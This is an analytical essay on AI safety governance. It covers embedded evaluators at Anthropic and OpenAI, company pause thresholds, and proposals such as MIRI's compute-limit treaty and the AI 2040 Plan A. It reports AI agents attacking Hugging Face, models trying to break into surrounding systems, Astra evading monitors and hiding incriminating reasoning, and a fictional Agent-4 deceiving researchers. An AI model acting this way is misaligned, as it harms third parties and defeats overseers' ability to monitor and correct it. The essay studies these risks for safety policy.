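In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team what it called employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see that information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares the evaluators to bank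 examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. It cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides what information falls into those categories.

METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic is a good test of what outsiders can learn when a company uses its strongest models only internally. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny, and METR accepted no payment. Its staff could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and reveal that the company was less certain in private, which no one could have discovered by using Claude.

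Anthropic's heavy redactions are the main weakness. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and describe in general terms what was missing, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

A committee of the British parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. The company's head for the UK and Ireland replied on 4 December in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White refused to provide the unredacted report, accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and repeated the company's argument that the information could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable concern if fast progress is itself dangerous, but it also means the evidence most relevant to takeoff speed is the hardest to publish.

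### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have employee-like access there too. OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and Apollo Research and Transluce published their own terms.

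| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |
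| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish findings |

Apollo Research will have to submit its reports to OpenAI, which may ask it to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the agreement.

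Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation board. But the pilot's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap, because such a model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

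Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise, and compares Goodfire's role to contract work. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

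Von Arx's objection is strong in light of the Hugging Face attack. A team at OpenAI had seen the agents communicating in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not know this. An evaluator who could read internal messages and talk freely to both groups might have connected the two, but one who could speak only to approved employees would have been much less likely to do so.

### How much evaluators can replace

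Embedded evaluators can restore some of the outside scrutiny that a company avoids by keeping a model to itself. In some respects they can do better than the public, because they can examine training records, unreleased models and written reasoning. But they depend on the company for access, which may affect what they write, whereas anyone who finds a fault in a public chatbot can publish it without asking the developer. METR acknowledged that during its OpenAI investigation, worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

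A team of six also cannot reproduce the variety of public use, in which millions of people with different jobs, languages and problems make unexpected requests. The team can look for failures its members have thought of, and AI agents can help them search. Evaluations can also be slow. Apollo's assessment will take four months, and the length of tasks that AI can complete has recently doubled in about that time. However, evaluators can warn a company's staff before publishing.

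Evaluators can help least with society's need for time to adapt. A published warning could help a government prepare for a model it has never seen, if the company allows enough detail. But it would not give teachers, doctors or small businesses practice using the model or coping with its mistakes. Transluce itself says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public transparency and oversight.

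## What safeguards and pause triggers follow from expecting gradual progress?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written policy that lists dangerous abilities and sets out what the company will do when a model acquires one. The company tests its models as they improve, and if a model reaches a threshold, the company must strengthen its safeguards and in some cases stop until it has done so. Such a policy works only if the company knows when a model is approaching a threshold, and how much warning it gets depends on how fast its models improve between tests.

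### How faster progress uses up a safety margin

Developers can't run a full set of tests for dangerous abilities every day, so a model that passes must be far enough below the threshold that its successors won't cross it before the next test. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, called for testing whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training run. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that halves the computing power needed for training counts as a doubling. The policy also called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a model that passed and the threshold. After fourfold growth, when the next test fell due, models would have needed a further 1.5-fold increase to reach the threshold.

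Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version now in force, gives an example of normal progress in which effective compute grows ninefold a year, with a factor of three each from more computing power and better algorithms. Doubling that pace squares the yearly growth, to 81-fold. The table applies the old buffer to the normal pace, twice that pace and four times that pace.

| Pace of progress | Growth in six months | Fourfold growth, when a test is due | Sixfold growth, when the buffer is gone |
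|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 times | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| Twice normal | 9 times | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Four times normal | 81 times | 1.9 months | 2.4 months |

A developer that tested every six months would be testing well within the buffer at the normal pace of progress, but if progress were twice as fast, a model could cross the threshold about a month before the next test.

Tests tied to effective compute always come before the buffer runs out, because they fall due sooner as progress speeds up. But faster progress also gives staff less time to run each test, interpret the results and put safeguards in place. They have 2.2 months at the normal pace, about five weeks at twice the pace and 17 days at four times the pace.

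Anthropic struggled to meet a less demanding schedule than that. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests in 2024 three days after the three-month deadline. It decided that the deadline encouraged rushed work and extended it to six months. It also dropped the sixfold figure because its tests couldn't reliably predict how much a model would gain from further scaling. The company considered the risk minimal while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might need such predictions later. It was relying on continuity in inputs, since one large jump between successive models would make any of these schedules fail.

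### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic originally promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptably low, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included that promise. Williams and Freund, writing for the research centre GovAI, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this amounted to a commitment to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

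By early 2026 the company was finding it hard to tell whether the promise applied. On 10 February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy and withdrew the promise.

Its reason was competition. If one developer paused while the rest carried on, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it won't commit to the second list alone. It still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which involve models past the automated-research threshold:

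- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

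Neither situation looks likely soon. OpenAI has built what it calls an automated research intern, so Anthropic would have trouble showing that nobody else is close. It also can't easily get strong evidence about every rival's private safeguards. In a close race, the decision depends on Anthropic's own judgement. The company says it remains free to pause at any time and would strongly consider it.

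In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the company has basically given up hard commitments in favour of arguments that seem reasonable to it, though he credits it with admitting this. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying that the old policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, but a promise to pause is most useful when rivals are close, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue.

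Anthropic's current threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. The second test also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic has clarified this definition twice since February. In July it decided that a steady pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have slowed badly without AI. It concedes that the threshold has been hard to define in practice.

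It also takes months to confirm that the pace of progress has doubled. The best models had been gaining about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index. After three months at twice that rate, a model would be only 3.5 points above the trend, and one unusually good model could produce the same gap. The margin of error on METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace includes values above and below a doubling, so the company could already have doubled its pace and still need several more months of results to be sure.

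Crossing the threshold would not oblige Anthropic to stop. The following measures would give people more information about an acceleration but wouldn't slow it. The company plans to respond with ambitious security research, systematic checks of Claude's alignment, and comprehensive logs of its AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of sabotage. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Once a report covers a model past the threshold, an outside reviewer must see the full text if the public version leaves out important information.

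### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security. A model reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

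OpenAI describes the faster pace as a lagging indicator and gives one generation every four weeks as an example. If "several months" means three, the company would have built about three new generations before it was sure it had to stop. The research-scientist test is supposed to give earlier warning, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework never defines "superhuman" for this purpose. The same critique notes that self-improvement was the only tracked risk for which GPT-5.5 had no outside evaluators.

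OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. The current framework sets no fixed interval or numerical margin. The company tests models before each major release, and agents that it uses only internally if they are a substantial advance. It treats the results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. An internal safety group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide. They may relax the safeguards if a rival deploys an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, they must announce the change, it must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must remain more protective than the rival.

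The order to halt was first seriously tested in July 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, outside experts asked whether the company had already passed its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the attack didn't count as crossing that threshold, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

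The formal warning came on 7 August, after evaluations over the previous few days had left OpenAI unable to rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an upcoming model, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and continued the rest. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. So in practice, "halt further development" meant stopping only the work that did not yet comply. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, but it was still planning the revision on 18 August.

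The four weeks did produce better safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time when it ran without its usual protections, while Astra never tried. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor. It was less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning, and when researchers told it to sabotage certain tasks, it could sometimes evade the monitors. This is a concern for a developer that relies on written reasoning to decide when to stop, because that warning may become less reliable with each new model.

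OpenAI has since added more places to stop. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes a document from November in which the company divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before each move, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold release if the evidence is insufficient. The company can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but people take longer to respond. When a research agent reached an outside chatbot in September, monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training until 1 October.

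### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The September 2025 version had two such levels for AI research. A model reached the lower level if its use had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the higher level if it could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. The April 2026 update merged the AI research area with the one for misaligned models.

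In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training. A sixfold interval would use up Anthropic's old sixfold buffer, so Google DeepMind instead gets its margin from early-warning tests, which should flag a model before it reaches a critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some safeguards before that point. Its framework has no standard multiple like Anthropic's, so the amount of notice depends on where the company sets the threshold for each warning.

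Before the company releases a model that has reached a critical level, staff must make a detailed case that they have reduced the risk to a manageable level. Since September 2025, this requirement has also applied to large-scale internal use of models that reach the research thresholds. But the company largely assesses itself. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, considers it an improvement overall but finds the new governance section thin and the outside accountability limited.

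### Slowing the field and testing models like aircraft

A single company's threshold can't slow its competitors. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) suggested that alignment research could inform a decision about whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. It called for leading developers to agree on safety principles and ways to reduce racing, and for a "resilience ecosystem" of standards, monitoring and emergency teams, like the one people built to protect the internet.

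OpenAI did not say which measurement should trigger the slowdown, who would make the decision or how long it would last. It also overestimated how much time there was, expecting AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. By November 2026 it was reporting that it had used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals and asks for common measurements and incident reports across countries. Governments would still have to agree on a trigger, which those measurements and reports would make easier.

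In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed tests with legal force, based on the example of the US aviation regulator. Independent testers would examine every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biological weapons, for loss of control, and for automated research that could accelerate the other risks. The government could block or reverse a model's deployment if the results showed an unacceptable risk.

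Amodei's plan is gradualist because he wants rules to follow visible dangers. He explains that Anthropic used to ask mainly for transparency because a law written too early might have missed the real risks. He says Claude Mythos Preview showed it was time for more than transparency. He accepts that governments may later have to treat AI more like nuclear material, but he didn't want to call for that before the evidence supported it. Yet he also writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that governments' early steps were already at least a year behind. By November he was asking for a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

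If "deployment" means release to customers, the tests would also come too late for automated research, which a company can do with a model it never releases. A fixed limit on computing power would need regular revision. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer could match today's models after two years with a ninth of the computing power.

### AI as normal technology

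The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case for a gradualist plan in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as slowly. New methods may appear quickly, but companies have to turn them into products, and people then have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise production.

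Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Such failures give hospitals good reason to move slowly, and regulators often require them to. Makers of driverless cars had to collect years of experience on real roads, which more computing power could only partly replace. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, even if its abilities improve much faster.

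They doubt that developers can make a model safe in every setting, since a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. They would therefore put most defences where people use AI, with email filters, limits on what an agent may access, and fail-safes that stop it. They favour resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover, over restricting powerful AI to a few companies. They argue that restriction would give those companies too much power and make a failure at one of them more damaging.

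For the same reason, "AI as Normal Technology" cautions against pauses and other drastic measures. If AI is a normal technology, measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence could worsen inequality and the concentration of power. Restrictions are also hard to enforce once many groups know how to build the technology. The paper's plan has no single threshold at which everyone must stop. It relies on reports of accidents and misuse to show where defences are weak, so institutions need enough time to respond between early harms and disastrous ones, which they will have if diffusion takes decades.

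Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in 2025 that people already use chatbots at work without waiting for their employers to reorganise. A better objection, on the evidence of 2026, is that AI companies are an exception to slow diffusion, because they write their own rules and their staff adopt a new model within days. The attack on Hugging Face didn't depend on diffusion, because the agents came from a test inside one company.

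Planned Obsolescence attributes the disagreement over whether to slow AI development to different expectations about takeoff speed. Many sceptics think fully automated science would make research only modestly faster, or would just keep it from stagnating. If they are right, a pause would delay useful products for little benefit. But if AI could soon produce a century's worth of technology in a year or two, an extra year to absorb the first century's worth would be very valuable.

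Narayanan and Kapoor have kept measuring the gap between what AI can do and what people can rely on it to do. In February 2026, they and several colleagues tested the reliability of 14 models, including whether an agent gives the same result twice and copes with small changes to a task. They found reliability had improved much less than ability. This supports their view of hospitals and banks, which can't use an agent that fails unpredictably. It is less reassuring about AI research, where a company can run an experiment many times and keep only the successes. The models they tested also came before Mythos Preview and Astra.

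They have also accepted a limit to their argument. In a late 2025 article written jointly with contributors to "AI 2027", a scenario in which automated research runs out of control, they agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a few years. Both sides said a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and governments should watch for one. To do that, a government would need figures on how much research AI is doing inside AI companies and how fast their unreleased models are improving. Accident reports from hospitals and banks would not provide this information.

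## What safeguards and pause triggers follow from expecting an intelligence explosion?

Under the policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted, a company trains a model, tests it, and then decides what safeguards it needs. People who expect an intelligence explosion doubt there will be time to follow that order. In July 2026 the forecasters at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a different course. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the scenario assumes that without a deliberate slowdown, AI would go from outperforming top human experts at nearly everything to superintelligence in two months. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so this change could happen between two reports.

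MIRI's technical governance team gives another reason for stopping early. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that once a dangerous AI exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new models. If governments stop development before then, they can concentrate on large training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips.

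Plans based on this view differ in what they would restrict and who would impose the restrictions. The table compares six of them. "Situational Awareness" is a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI alignment researcher. "AI 2027" is an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), and William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025) for Forethought.

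| Plan | Assumed pace | Trigger | Who acts | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | A decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less | Alignment trouble while AI automates research | The US government, with the leading companies | Enough progress on alignment, or a rival catching up |
| "AI 2027", slowdown ending | About nine months from automated coding to superintelligence | Signs that the AI doing the research is misaligned | A committee of company and government officials | A safer replacement model |
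| MIRI's agreement | Months to a few years from automated research to far superhuman AI | A limit on training computation, and a ban on some research | A coalition led by the US and China | Years of proven success in alignment, and other controls |
| Plan A in "AI 2040" | Two months from expert-level AI to superintelligence | A halt to new training, then a shared ceiling on capability | The US and China | High confidence in alignment, around 2040 in the scenario |
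| "Superintelligence Strategy" | Years of progress within one year | A rival's bid for dominance through AI | Rival states | No fixed condition |
| "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" | A century of technological progress in a decade | None, since the work should start now | Governments and other institutions | No general halt to end |

### Saving a lead for the end

Aschenbrenner thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that huge numbers of AI systems working as researchers would then speed up their own improvement. He wanted the United States to reach AGI well ahead of China. Companies would first have to secure their models and research secrets, because theft could eliminate that lead almost immediately. He expected the government to take charge of the effort by 2027 or 2028.

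He suggested that a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it if alignment needed more time. A country two months ahead would have at most two months to spare. He did not name a measurement that would force a pause.

A developer gets more from such a delay if it waits until AI can do much of the safety research. If AI makes alignment research ten times as fast, a two-month delay is worth 20 months of earlier work. A company that stopped on its own today would have no lead left to use. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, defends a later pause as a backup in case nobody can negotiate a global one. Leading companies that took alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead lasted and use their most advanced AIs to work on alignment. Alexander calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better plan for a world that is still racing.

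Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined such a decision in *AI 2027*. In the autumn of 2027, a fictional American company is using an AI called Agent-4 to do its research. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 may be deceiving them, but no proof. A Chinese competitor is about two months behind. News of the problem leaks, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

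In the "race" ending, the committee continues with quick fixes. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and AI later kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and confirms that Agent-4 has been misleading people. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer models whose reasoning people can read. The government gives the company other American companies' computing power to keep it ahead.

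*AI 2027* is presented as a forecast and recommends neither of its endings, but it still illustrates well what can go wrong with saving a lead over competitors for the end. When the committee meets, Agent-4 is not yet superintelligent, but it already does most of the research and has had opportunities to sabotage it. The committee also has to act on ambiguous evidence, at the moment when stopping seems to sacrifice the most.

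### Halting before automated research

MIRI's draft agreement would move that decision much earlier, to stop progress before anyone builds an AI that could automate AI research. Training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

Developers passed the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations some time ago. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. If outsiders' guess of 10²⁷ for Claude Mythos Preview is right, that model used a thousand times the limit. Under the limit, people could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones at close to the present scale.

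To enforce the limit, governments would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

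Better algorithms would gradually make this limit ineffective, as they would the one Amodei proposed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years of research, a run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, could match an earlier run of 10²⁴. A single discovery could bring that date forward, since the transformer saved about as much computation as two ordinary years of progress.

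The agreement would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade verification. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because otherwise the limit would eventually have to cover home computers. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, and legal training runs could use only approved methods.

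By one estimate, an American pause alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. The draft therefore puts both governments on an executive council, backed by a technical body, and uses sanctions and export controls against countries that refuse to join. If these measures failed, members could disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

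The halt could last decades. The suggested conditions for ending it include years of success in alignment research, expert agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

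### Raising a ceiling in steps

Plan A also starts with a halt, but its aim is to build more capable AI slowly under an agreement between the United States and China. In the scenario, the two countries make a deal in 2029 and temporarily stop all new training. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, both would control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them to data centres that the other side could inspect. The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips.

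Training resumes in the early 2030s under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. Companies have to publish their research methods but keep the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private, so that nobody can copy a frontier model for a secret project. In the mid-2030s the two governments pause again, with AI at about the level of the best human experts. In this AI Futures Project scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, compared with 2030 if the governments had done nothing.

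The second pause comes at the highest capability level at which the planners think people could still control a misaligned AI. Guards would search anyone leaving the data centres, and outside connections would be so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor the AI's work.

If talks with China fail, the AI Futures Project falls back on Plan B. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to get a deal. American companies should resume only if China seems determined to race, and should then go as slowly as they can without losing while the government tries to slow China down.

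A government could begin with rules for its own companies. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers several, starting with a temporary pause in which companies must use all their computing power to serve customers. A looser rule would reserve 70% of that power for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for improving models.

Another option is to forbid companies from using a model for AI research until about nine months after its training ends. The public would then usually get a model before the model helped build its successor, which would restore some of the learning that is lost when companies deploy models internally first. The rule would have its largest effect if takeoff was fast, so someone who expects slow progress would have less reason to object to it.

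When the group published these options, it thought the ideal rule would be a limit on risk, enforced by independent assessors inside the companies. In its example, a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover, and regulation that still keeps the United States ahead of China reduces this to about 40%. With three leading companies, each could run a risk of roughly 1% a month. At exactly 1%, the combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months. In this example, a country that slows down only as far as its lead allows still faces great danger. The limit also works only if assessors can tell a 1% risk from a 3% one, which nobody has shown they can do. By December, according to Lifland, the group favoured caps on the computing power used for AI research and no longer thought risk assessments were the right way to set the pace for now.

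### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that does not depend on a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and model it on nuclear deterrence. If one country made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and could eventually bomb data centres.

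To prepare, states would have to make clear what would provoke an attack and build data centres away from cities. They would also have to know what their rivals were doing, which would be difficult if an intelligence explosion needed only software and existing data centres. OpenAI took 68 days to respond effectively to misbehaviour by its own agents. A foreign government would have less access, and at the default pace in *AI 2040* it would have only about two months between expert-level AI and superintelligence.

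Deterrence would work best if states acted on early signs, such as a company handing its research over to AI. But the companies' own definitions of automated research are hard to apply, and a rival that misread ordinary progress as a bid for dominance might start a war. The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues has the advantage that states can threaten one another without trust or a signed agreement. However, the threat doesn't guarantee anyone time for alignment research, and it could fail if each government believed its own project fell just short of provoking a response.

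Plan A draws on the same logic but makes the vulnerability deliberate. In the scenario, the United States puts its new data centres in Mongolia and China puts its own in Canada, so each side's new chips are within the other's reach. If the deal collapses, both lose the computing power they gained under it.

### Decisions that cannot wait

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" covers other problems besides alignment. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect several to arrive close together, including new weapons, AI-assisted dictatorship, claims to resources in space, and the question of whether digital minds have rights. At ten times the usual pace, the three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to the bombing of Hiroshima would take less than four months.

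They accept that people can leave some problems to more capable AI advisers. Curing a disease is a reasonable example, since a cure would still be useful if it came later. But a problem can't wait if someone may settle it permanently in the meantime. Once a small group controls an AI-run army, for instance, it can ignore any law written afterwards. Rules on who may command such systems and who may claim territory in space therefore need to be in place early, when nobody yet knows who will benefit from breaking them.

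This kind of preparation needs no pause trigger, and little is lost if progress turns out to be slow. But it can't replace a trigger, because even good rules about power or property won't help if no one can control the AI.

### What people could learn during a slowdown

All these plans allow some learning, but they differ on which AIs people should learn from. Under MIRI's agreement, researchers would have plenty of time to study existing models, train smaller ones by approved methods and develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars. But no one could observe how a more capable model behaves, and the research ban might prohibit some alignment work that depends on new training methods.

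Under Plan A, researchers would spend years working with expert-level AIs in guarded data centres. They would deliberately create a few misaligned models to study their behaviour, and use the rest for alignment research once they had reason to trust them. This would come much closer to the conditions that matter, although it couldn't show how a superintelligence would behave on the first critical try.

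Scher and colleagues doubt that AI can do alignment research safely. Early systems may be too weak to solve the alignment problem, and stronger ones are more likely to be dangerous before it is solved. Developers also need these AIs to be aligned already, or to do useful work under control despite being misaligned.

The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a full and lasting halt, which it calls Plan S. In a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the group says a long halt is better than Plan A if the agreement is stable and more capable AIs would add more danger than help. Plan A is better if the agreement is likely to collapse, because researchers would have made more progress by then. Neither condition depends much on takeoff speed, so people with similar fears of a fast takeoff can recommend opposite uses of a pause.

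### The cost of acting too early

If AI proves to be a normal technology, an early halt would delay medicines and economic growth to prevent something that was never going to happen. It would also give governments new powers to monitor computers and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement gives up benefits and could help authoritarian governments. They reply that even a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable in any other industry, and that without an agreement, as few as one to ten people might control a superintelligence.

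The argument shows that a precaution can be worthwhile under uncertainty even if it requires great sacrifices, but it doesn't show that the proposed halt would work. A halt that collapsed after ten years, with secret projects still running, might remove much less than the full 10%.

Astral Codex Ten adds that stopping a technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make, and presents Plan A as a way to avoid that, because expert-level AIs would still cure diseases and produce very rapid growth during the slowdown. This argument depends on the scenario's economic forecasts. If expert-level AI turned out to be less useful than forecast, the same restrictions would do more harm and bring less benefit.

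### Enforcing a halt

Agreements between rivals often fail. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. The planners therefore want to finish within a decade or two. The missing 1.5% of chips sets a similar deadline, because the planners estimate that a secret project using those chips would need more than ten years to set off an intelligence explosion.

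Building new data centres during the agreement makes its collapse more dangerous, because the race would restart with more computing power. Tom Davidson has criticised Plan A for this. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, accepts that building them makes sense only if secret projects are a serious threat and both verification and the destruction of the new chips are reliable. Reliable destruction seems the hardest condition to meet, since each government would have to let a rival destroy some of its most valuable property. MIRI's agreement, by Scher and colleagues, also leaves existing chips in place, so a country that broke it openly could begin training quickly. The agreement relies on inspections and on other states' willingness to intervene.

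Inspectors can count chips more easily than governments can agree on what to allow. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how countries would see each other's computing power but hardly explains how they would make decisions. The planners answer that governments would discuss any research they disliked and perhaps agree to ban it. That answer lacks detail, which matters because the agreement's main trigger is a ceiling that two rivals must repeatedly agree to raise. MIRI's numerical limits are cruder, but each side can tell whether the other has broken them.

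These gaps are easier to find in Plan A because it was worked out year by year. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) notes that nobody has publicly tested a rival plan in similar depth, so other plans may have hidden problems too.

### Changing forecasts

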